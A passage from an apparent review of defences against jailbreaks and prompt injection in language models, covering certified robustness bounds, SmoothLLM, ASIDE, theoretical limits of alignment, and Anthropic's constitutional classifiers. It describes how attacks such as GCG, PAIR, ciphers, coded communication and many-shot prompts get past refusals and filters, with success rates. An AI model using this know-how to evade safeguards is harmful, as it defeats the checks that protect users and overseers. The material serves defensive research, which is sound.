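Attention was harder to limit because it scores pairs of tokens by multiplying vectors computed from their hidden states. A small change in one vector changes the score more when the other vector is long, so standard attention has no limit on amplification that holds for every input. Newhouse and colleagues made the scores smaller, which limits amplification as long as the hidden states stay short. They also removed normalisation, because dividing by a small spread can greatly enlarge a difference.

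The approach worked on a small scale. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 learned to predict Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though the researchers warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Their larger models had 145 million parameters and learned from internet text. In the table, the cap is the largest stretching factor they allowed in a weight matrix, and accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

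| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest entry in a hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Cap of 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Cap of 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Cap of 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a useful bound was right about half as often as the baseline. To match the baseline, the researchers had to raise the cap to 16 and train on four times as much text. With that cap, a single feed-forward sublayer can stretch a difference by a factor of up to about 227. The hidden states can also grow, which weakens the bound on attention, and these effects multiply across layers. A bound of $10^{264}$ certifies nothing, because the radius it gives is too small to contain any other text.

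The real amplification is probably much smaller than the bound. The hidden states of the model with the cap of 16 stayed about a thousand times smaller than the baseline's, which suggests that the model operates far from the worst case. It may therefore be fairly robust, but the bound can't prove this, and Newhouse and colleagues didn't test it by attacking their language models.

They tested robustness on two small image classifiers. Both were right about 45% of the time on unaltered pictures, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,619. As the attacker made larger changes to the pictures, the classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy. This supports the general idea, but sentences can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pictures can.

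### Attention as the obstacle

Recent work on images suggests that size alone doesn't prevent tight bounds on amplification. Most earlier certified image classifiers had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues built models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of no more than 1, using weight matrices that only rotate or reflect vectors and so never increase the difference between two inputs. Certified accuracy kept improving as the models grew.

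But Hu and colleagues left out attention because there is no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant. Their models combine information by shifting part of each position's vector to a neighbouring position. That suits pictures, where neighbouring patches are usually related. A language model has to connect words that may be far apart, and a fixed shift can't select the relevant ones.

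Other researchers have tried to calculate tighter limits for unmodified attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied how far the output of a single attention head can move when its inputs vary within given sets. Ataei proves that the difficulty lies in the multiplication that produces the attention scores, not in the softmax function that turns scores into weights, which is usually blamed. When the token doing the reading and a token being read can both vary continuously, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, so no known method solves every such case efficiently. If the reading token stays fixed, the exact answer is easy to compute.

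The exact answer is also easy to compute when each word can be replaced only from a short list. Twenty words with five options each allow about 95 trillion texts, but Ataei's method finds the worst one without trying them all. For continuous changes, the method gave tighter limits than a standard technique on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

These results don't yet amount to a certificate for a language model. Ataei's limits cover one attention head at a time, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads, along with feed-forward sublayers and normalisation. A typical calculation took more than six minutes with the reading token at position 12, and modern prompts can run to many thousands of tokens.

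A less strict option is to discourage sensitivity during training. In *ART*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) argue that a single Lipschitz bound is loose because it treats every direction of change alike. Their method estimates how strongly each input number can affect each output of attention, and adds the total to the training loss as a penalty. They tested it on BERT, an older language model, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. An attack that swaps words for synonyms cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%. With the penalty, accuracy was 91.9% without an attack and 85.3% under it. The penalty's advantage over the best earlier defence, which reached 84.4%, was small on this attack but about 11 or 12 points on two others. These experiments show that a transformer can become much less sensitive to word swaps without a strict limit on its layers, but they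 don't involve refusals, and the attacks preserve the form of the text.

### Measuring the distance between texts

Any certificate depends on a measure of distance, and the usual measures don't suit text. Image certificates compare two lists of numbers of the same length, but texts differ in length, and if an attacker inserts one letter at the start, every later letter shifts by one position. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead uses edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one text into another. For example, "bomb" and "tomb" are one edit apart.

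They first had to find a version of edit distance that works inside a network, where the characters have become vectors. Under their version, replacing a vector costs the distance between the old one and the new one, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. They could then calculate a bound for each layer and multiply the bounds as before. If the correct category leads another by a margin $g$, and one edit can change that margin by at most $G$, the category stays ahead for at least

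$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. A margin of 2.7 with a $G$ of 1 therefore certifies two edits.

The researchers trained classifiers to keep $G$ low and tested them on sorting news stories by topic. For 38.80% of the stories, they could prove that the classifier was right and would remain right after any single edit. For any two edits, the figure was 13.93%. The method was about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones and the first to give a certain, rather than probable, guarantee for more than one edit. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which process short stretches of characters and do not use attention.

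### Voting over altered copies

Some defences take a similar approach without changing the network. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of the optimised strings in GCG attacks. On two open models, changing about 10% of the characters in such a string usually stopped it from working.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt and randomly changes some characters in each copy. The model answers all of them, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If most are harmless, the system returns one of the harmless answers. With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and about 51% on Llama 2. With one type of change, two copies cut the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

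Robey and colleagues also give a certificate. If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of producing a harmless answer, the probability that at least half of $N$ copies do so is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and ten copies, this comes to 99.4%. However, the calculation of $\alpha$ assumes that the attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the string have changed. The certificate therefore covers only attacks already known to be fragile, whereas a Lipschitz certificate makes no assumption about how the attacker found the change.

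Prompts in ordinary language are less fragile. The PAIR attack, for example, uses a second language model to reword the request. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. A capable model can still follow a role-play prompt that contains a few typing errors.

The random changes also make the model less accurate on harmless requests. With 5% of the characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On another test, Robey and colleagues avoided most of the loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote indicated no attack.

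### Why a few edits don't cover a rewritten prompt

The certificates for edit distance cover one or two edits, and jailbreaks need far more. In Robey and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the optimised string, so adding such a string to a request takes 95 insertions. A persona or a story adds hundreds of characters, and a cipher replaces nearly every character of the request.

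Better mathematics could extend the certificates to more edits, but the model would soon have to refuse harmless text. The average request in those experiments was about 73 characters long without the string. Any text of up to 95 characters is within 95 edits of such a request, because an attacker can replace all 73 characters and insert up to 22 more. A model with a certificate for 95 edits around that request would therefore have to refuse every text of up to 95 characters, including a question about the weather.

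Edit distance fails for small changes as well. Two insertions turn "legal" into "illegal", and a good model should respond to the difference. Defenders want a distance that is small whenever two prompts ask for the same thing, however they are worded. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) moves in this direction by using changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead of random character changes. It reports a better balance between robustness and normal performance than other defences on three models and three attacks. But a proof would need an exact definition of which texts have the same meaning, and finding one would already solve much of the problem.

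A certificate also guarantees that the model will respond to nearby versions of a prompt as it does to the original. This helps if the model refuses the original, but if it answers a harmful request in cipher, a certificate around that prompt would guarantee that it answers nearby versions too.

### Marking which words are data

In an ordinary model, the word "delete" starts with the same vector in a user's command as in an email, so the model must use context to distinguish instructions from data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a different starting vector depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Unlike a limit on amplification, this separation requires no measure of distance.

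The software leaves the vectors of instruction tokens unchanged. For data tokens, it divides the entries of the vector into pairs and gives each pair a quarter-turn:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The pair $(1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$, and $(3,2)$ becomes $(-2,3)$. The new vector is at right angles to the old one and has the same length. The distances between data tokens also stay the same, so "cat" is still as close to "kitten" as before. This lets the model reuse much of what it learned in pretraining, although it needs some fine-tuning to adapt to the turned vectors. The quarter-turn is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters.

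The software needs each token's role in advance. An email program has this information because the email and the user's command come from different places. Developers often mark data with special symbols in the text. An attacker who writes the email can sometimes imitate those symbols but can't stop the software from rotating the email's vectors.

Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned three versions of each on the same 51,800 ordinary examples, with no training against attacks. The first version had the quarter-turn. The second had the usual design, with special tokens and a prompt to tell the model which parts were data. The third used an earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned vector to every data token.

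The separation test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the usual design, while ISE did not consistently improve it. Two measures of general usefulness barely changed, except that one fell for Mistral 7B.

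### Fixed turns and learned offsets

ISE and ASIDE both mark the role of every token at the start, yet their results differ. Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer. With both methods, the probes classified every token correctly at the first step. In later layers, their accuracy with ISE fell to about the level of the usual design, while with ASIDE it stayed higher. ISE's learned offset apparently fades faster than ASIDE's quarter-turn as the layers process the text.

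They also found a direction in the hidden states associated with instructions. In the usual design, 39% of the tokens in an instruction planted in the data had a positive component along it, compared with 15% under ASIDE. In another experiment, when they gave the planted instruction unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the ASIDE model followed it almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself, rather than a side effect of fine-tuning, causes much of the improvement.

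### Results on prompt injection

The next table gives average attack success rates for the six models, calculated from the results Zverev and colleagues report for each. An attack succeeds if the output violates the original instruction, as defined by each benchmark. In the direct attacks, unlike the indirect ones, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break the developer's rules.

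| Benchmark | Type of attack | Usual design | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text | indirect | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA-code | indirect | 15.4% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| StruQ-ID | indirect | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | indirect | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| TensorTrust | direct | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | direct | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Purple | direct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 70.3% |
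| RuLES | direct | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

ASIDE had the lowest average attack success rate on every benchmark except RuLES, where it tied with the usual design. The clearest gain was on BIPIA-text, where attack success rates fell for all six models. The StruQ-OOD averages are less reassuring because nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged about 50% with the usual design and 49% with ASIDE. Qwen3's results with the usual design also varied widely between training runs.

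The paper's text describes ISE as slightly better than the usual design on StruQ-OOD, but the figures for the individual models average to a higher attack success rate for ISE. Either way, ISE's learned offset had little effect in these tests.

A success rate of 28% or 36% is still far too high for a system that reads email and can act on it. But ASIDE lowered the rates without any safety training, so developers could combine it with training against injections and with safeguards outside the model.

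### When the attacker is the user

In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, and a chatbot is supposed to treat the user's text as an instruction. ASIDE therefore leaves that text's vectors unchanged, and the request enters the network as it would in an ordinary model. A developer could mark everything the user types as data, but the chatbot would then learn to ignore all requests, including harmless ones. Zverev and colleagues limit their proposal to systems in which it is clear from the start which text is instructions and which is data, and leave general-purpose assistants to later work.

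The main ASIDE experiments include no jailbreak benchmark. The models also had no safety training, so they had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. The direct attacks are the closest available evidence because, as in a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate by about nine percentage points on two of those benchmarks and by three on another. It did not lower the average on RuLES, where the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.0% to 78.4%. These results probably overstate the benefit against jailbreaks, because the tests involve a user trying to break a developer's rule, whereas many jailbreaks ask for something harmful in a disguised form.

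Separation might help more when a user imitates another speaker. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, the user writes invented assistant replies into the prompt, and the software can identify them as the user's text. If the model's real replies had their own kind of vector, the network could distinguish them from the invented ones from the start. The method would have to handle more than two roles and conversations of several turns. Zverev and colleagues suggest further rotations for additional roles, but they tested only two roles and single exchanges. A request in cipher would still be the user's own instruction, so marking its source would make no difference.

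## The view that no constraint inside the model will be enough

Every proposal so far fails to stop some jailbreaks. Recovery training did little against AutoDAN, for example, and rotating the vectors of data tokens doesn't change how the model receives a user's own request. Some researchers think any useful model will be vulnerable to some jailbreaks, whatever its architecture.

Supporters of this view start from the fact that a useful model has to let context change its answers. A question about poisons deserves a fuller reply in a toxicology course than in a message about a hated neighbour. But the user writes the context, and the model usually can't check it, so there is probably some context that would get an answer the model should have refused. Two papers formalize parts of this argument. If the argument is right, better constraints inside the model may make jailbreaks longer or harder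 to find, but some protection will have to come from outside the model.

### A model as a mixture of behaviours

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Its argument doesn't depend on how the layers work, so if its assumptions hold, it would apply to a monotone transformer as much as to an ordinary one.

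Pretraining text comes from many sources, some polite and some vicious. Wolf and colleagues therefore write the model's probabilities $P$ as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved part before the model receives a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt then changes the weights. If a text is more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$, the model treats it as evidence that more of the same should follow. After a prompt $s$, the weight of the ill-behaved part is

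$$w(s)=\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and every sentence of the prompt is three times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. The odds in favour of the ill-behaved part start at 1 to 999, and each sentence triples them. After three sentences, the ill-behaved part has a weight of 2.6%. After seven, the odds are 2,187 to 999 and the weight is about 69%, and after ten it is 98%.

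If better safety training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, cutting $\alpha$ to one in a million, the attacker needs 13 sentences instead of seven to bring the weight above half.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem makes this pattern general. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from $-1$ for very bad behaviour to $+1$ for very good. They assume that the ill-behaved part has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before it. They also assume that each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ favours it over $P_+$ by at least $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Then, for any small margin $\epsilon$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

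$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

In the example, $\beta$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so a margin of 0.1 gives a prompt of about ten sentences. Training can lengthen the prompt by reducing $\alpha$, but under these assumptions it removes the problem only if $\alpha$ is exactly zero. That is hard in a network whose softmax gives every token some probability.

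Some common precautions also just lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If a developer puts a safety instruction before the user's text, the attacker must add text roughly in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. A developer could sample $n$ answers and return the best-behaved one, but this adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt, or about four in the example when $n$ is 100. Unlike a filter, which can return nothing, this method always returns an answer.

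In the proof, the attacker builds the prompt by sampling from $P_-$, so the prompt is filled with the bad behaviour itself, much as in many-shot jailbreaking. Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model to behave badly and used its text as the prompt for the original. For agreeableness, their fitted values predicted a tipping point at about three sentences, and the original model's behaviour changed at a similar length. A default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

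Wolf and colleagues also fitted $\beta$ for the pretrained model and found it was about a fifth of the chat model's value. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee depends on the assumption that each bad sentence adds at least a minimum amount of evidence, however many have come before. Any model's probabilities can be split mathematically into two parts, but whether this assumption holds depends on how the model behaves. Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues tried could weaken this assumption. If the well-behaved part includes many texts that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal, a harmful opening is weaker evidence for the ill-behaved part. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to cases where the evidence per sentence fades slowly, as a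 power of the prompt's length. If it faded fast enough, the total would never outweigh a small $\alpha$, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and the experiments measured attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. An unpleasant sentence is much easier to produce than a correct set of instructions for a weapon. Proving that a prompt exists doesn't give an attacker a way to find it, so the theorem is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for the two most resistant services it tested.

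### Changing the decision but not the meaning

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), Chen, Liu and Cao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences look inside the network instead. They argue that in an ideal model, refusal would depend only on whether a request is harmful, so no change that kept the harmful meaning could turn a refusal into an answer. They study the small changes that break this rule, which they call refusal-escape directions. These are changes to the vectors that enter the network, whereas the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is a direction in the hidden states of later layers.

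To find one, take the input vectors $X$ of a harmful prompt and choose a direction in the final hidden state along which the model moves from refusing to answering. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the reading along that direction, which gives the effect of each input number on the model's inclination to answer. Next, assume that near $X$ the model's understanding of the harmful meaning depends only on changes within a certain set of directions, the subspace $U$. Subtract the part of the gradient that lies in $U$, written $P_Ug$:

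$$R=g-P_Ug$$

If $R$ is zero, no small change that keeps the meaning can affect the decision. Otherwise, $R$ is a refusal-escape direction. Moving the input along it makes the model more likely to answer while leaving the harmful meaning the same, to a first approximation.

A made-up input with two numbers makes this concrete. Let the first number carry the harmful meaning and the second the tone, and let the gradient be $(-2,\,0.5)$. More harm makes the model less inclined to answer, while a friendlier tone makes it more inclined. Removing the harm part leaves

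$$R=(0,\;0.5)$$

If the reading must rise by 3 before the model answers, and the gradient stays the same, an attacker can produce that rise by moving the tone six units. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so Chen and colleagues picture a jailbreak as a path of many such steps.

### Tracing the escape to its sources

To find out where $R$ comes from, Chen and colleagues follow the gradient backwards through the network. After each step of the computation, they split it into a part that matches the harmful meaning and a remainder. On the way back through step $t$, some of the matching part can leak into the remainder, which gives

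$$R_t=B_t+J_t^{\top}R_{t+1}$$

Here $B_t$ is the leak at that step, and $J_t^{\top}$, the Jacobian with its rows and columns exchanged, carries the later remainder back through it. Repeating this as far as the input, where the remainder is $R$, and grouping the leaks by the part of the transformer that causes them gives

$$R=S_{\text{norm}}+S_{\text{attn}}+S_{\text{ffn}}+S_{\text{res}}+S_{\text{end}}$$

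The first four terms collect the leaks in normalisation, attention, the feed-forward sublayers and the residual connections, so a monotone layer directly constrains the source of only one term. The last term, the terminal source, comes from the final hidden state and measures how much the decision to answer depends on something other than the harmful meaning. If a demand for a cheerful opening makes the model more willing to answer, part of that effect falls under this term. Chen and colleagues connect it with the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

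The sum is exact for any choice of $U$, because it follows from the chain rule for derivatives. Its exactness is therefore no evidence that the chosen subspace captures harmful meaning. The terms can also cancel, so a network may have leaks in every part and still have no escape direction at the input.

### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Attention and the feed-forward sublayers have many weights that training can adjust. Normalisation, residual connections and the terminal source give training much less to adjust, because whether they contribute depends mostly on the hidden states around them. Chen and colleagues prove that each of these three sources is zero throughout a region of harmful inputs only if an exact geometric condition holds across a larger region containing it. If the condition fails, the source is non-zero at inputs arbitrarily close to every point of the larger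 region.

Attention and the feed-forward sublayers therefore have to remove the escape directions. They can do this by reshaping the hidden states so that the conditions hold, producing leaks that cancel the others, or preventing a leak from affecting the input. But they also have to produce good answers to harmless requests.

The proof of a conflict uses a property of real-analytic functions, a very smooth class that includes polynomials and exponentials. If two such functions agree throughout a small patch, they agree everywhere in the connected region around it. So if the sublayers exactly cancel the escape directions throughout a patch of harmful inputs, their combined effect is also fixed on nearby harmless inputs. If good answers to those harmless inputs require a different effect, no setting of the weights can meet both requirements.

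The trade-off is conditional. Chen and colleagues argue that a perfect match between the two demands would be very unusual, but they don't prove that the demands differ in every model. A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns only exact cancellation. Under its assumptions, it rules out a perfect result but not a very large improvement. For example, the softplus function from the monotone layers is real-analytic, yet its value is about two billionths at $-20$ and about 20 at $+20$. Similarly, a network might make the escape directions negligible for harmful requests and still answer harmless ones well. Chen and colleagues accept that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and they leave its drawbacks to later work.

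### Following a prompt as it becomes a jailbreak

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on five open models: Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. The five attacks they used were GCG; AutoDAN; GPTFuzzer, which mutates existing jailbreak templates; TAP, which uses a second language model to search through possible prompts; and ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it in a scenario. They collected 100 pairs of prompts for each combination of model and attack, 2,500 in all. In every pair the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, so the experiments don't measure how often the attacks work.

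The researchers lined up the words that the two prompts shared and filled the gaps with vectors of zeros. They then moved the input in a straight line from the plain version to the jailbreak, and another model judged the outputs along the path. On the two Qwen models, many outputs already counted as jailbreaks within the first 5% of the path. On Llama and Gemma, this usually happened between 20% and 60%. The points where GCG succeeded were more spread out, perhaps because its odd strings work only when they are nearly complete.

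They also found that movement along the escape direction accounted for close to 100% of the shift towards answering, for all models and attacks. Of the five sources, the terminal source pushed most consistently towards an answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks mainly exploit influences on the decision that have little to do with how the model interprets the harm.

Much of this result follows from the set-up. Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of harmful meaning. They assumed that whatever affects the decision to refuse the plain prompt is its harmful meaning, and they set that direction to zero at every added token. Their versions of GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer leave the original request intact and add text around it. The path changes only the added tokens, where the harmful-meaning direction is zero by definition, so the share has to be about 100% whatever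 the model does. The results for TAP and ReNeLLM are more informative because those attacks reword the request itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that future work should compare successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and harmless rewording, and should test whether suppressing escape directions prevents jailbreaks.

The theory also describes small, continuous changes to vectors, but a user can only replace whole tokens. A point 5% of the way along the path from one token to another doesn't correspond to any text a user could type. The theory further assumes that a fixed set of directions captures the harmful meaning near each input. A cipher replaces almost every token at once and keeps the meaning through a rule that connects them all, so a theory based on small changes may miss what matters most. Chen and colleagues mention this kind of dependence across many tokens as a limit of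 their approach.

Both papers give reasons to expect that retraining or redesigning a model will leave some failures, and a developer who expects failures needs a way to catch them. Neither paper proves that a particular commercial model can be jailbroken in practice.

### Classifiers around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its safeguard classifiers from a list of plain-English rules, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for each rule. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and used them to fine-tune two classifiers.

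One classifier checks the prompt. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold, so the answer can reach the user as it is generated. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours. They knew how the system was built. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. In many of the best reports, participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist.

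Sharma and colleagues then reran a tenth of the attackers' prompts with different protections. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. A prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The starting rates were low because the attackers had often changed the questions so much that even an unprotected model didn't give the answer they wanted. Even so, the classifiers stopped far more of these attacks than safety training did.

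The prototype was unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on that traffic by only 0.38 percentage points over the model alone, and it used 23.7% more compute. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. But the 405 attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype and never tested this later version.

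### A cheaper system that attackers did test

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, comes closer to combining the two. It begins with weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't received the prompt. The disguises also reduced the model's performance. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such attack and to 32.3% with another.

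The researchers first replaced the prompt classifier with one that judges the prompt and answer together, and found that they no longer needed a separate answer classifier. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only the roughly 10% of traffic that looked suspicious.

In the final version, a linear probe on the main model's hidden states does the first check. This adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced those hidden states. Training averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer, and gives most weight to the places where the probe scores harm as most likely. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score even if the answer later turns harmful. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines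 both scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

The table shows what attackers found in each system. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Cost is relative to the earlier design.

| System | Cost | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
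|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly uses much less compute than the earlier one, but its refusal rate improved less than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the earlier design's rate was only 0.073% in the new tests.

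The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the finds were independent, 198,000 attempts at the rate found for the two-classifier cascade would turn up at most one serious jailbreak nearly half the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The questions, the rewards and the protected models also changed between rounds. The evidence does show that the final system needs much less compute, without any obvious loss of protection. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model.

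A result like this depends on who is attacking. The paid attackers found no such jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Zhu and colleagues' automated search also got past Anthropic's classifiers in at least 92% of exchanges. Bugs in the surrounding software can also affect the result. In the 2025 test, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

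### The limits of filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be computationally intractable for a filter with only black-box access to a model to screen out harmful prompts and answers. It concludes that developers can't make a model safe by relying on a separate filter to judge what is harmful.

Suppose a user and a model share a code that the filter doesn't have the computing power to break. The filter can't tell an encrypted request for a recipe from an encrypted request for a nerve agent, so it has to allow both or block both. A milder gap between model and filter already exists. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and the larger classifier in Anthropic's newest system is a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5.

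A filter can still block messages it can't decode. Sharma and colleagues trained their prompt classifier to reject attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the message might be. The classifier therefore also blocks some people with harmless reasons for using a code, which again trades usefulness for safety. This loss may be small if few people need such codes.

The objection also doesn't fully apply to the newest classifiers, because their probe uses the model's own hidden states. If the model has decoded a message, those states may contain traces of its meaning that no outside filter could recover from the text. Nobody has proved that a probe avoids the problem, and an attacker can try to mislead the probe too. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* gives a reason to expect more from safeguards connected to the model's internal computations than from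 filters that only receive text.

Anyone running an open model can leave out these safeguards, or the probe that Zhang and colleagues built. A constraint on the layers comes with the weights, so it would still apply unless the user rebuilt or retrained the network.

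## Whether monotone layers block the moves that jailbreakers make

A constraint that comes with the weights is useful only if it stops something attackers do. In malware detection, monotone constraints have almost completely stopped one common attack, in which the attacker only adds harmless-looking material to a file, but jailbreakers have more options.

### Attackers who can only add

A malware author trying to evade a detector still needs the program to work. Removing the code that steals passwords would defeat the purpose, and changing arbitrary bytes would probably break the program. Adding material is much easier, because a Windows program can contain sections that never run. The author can fill one with content typical of harmless software, which may outweigh the malicious part in an ordinary neural network.

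Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, compares this weakness to a rule of the form "A and B and not C means malware". An attacker who discovers the rule only has to add C to evade it. A network with no negative weights can't learn such a rule, for the same reason that a circuit without NOT gates can't compute it.

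Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the idea on MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a program. Their attack used full knowledge of the network to append bytes to 1,000 malicious files. It got 95.4% of them past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the non-negative version. They also built a non-negative spam filter that looks for 10,000 common words. Adding seven words typical of legitimate email got every spam message in one collection past an ordinary filter, but no added word could help against the non-negative one.

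Newer detectors lose less performance when there is no attack. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tests MalSets, a detector of malicious Android apps, against attackers who can graft up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps onto a malicious one. MalSets turns each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, into a separate vector. For each entry, it keeps the largest value across all the vectors (max pooling), then adds up these maximums with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. None of five attacks got a detected app past MalSets, even when the attacker had its weights.

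The table shows how often attacks worked with and without the constraint, and how much the constraint reduced performance when there was no attack. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Evasion without constraint | Evasion with constraint | Performance without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (Fleshman and colleagues) | 95.4% | 0.6% | accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.4% |
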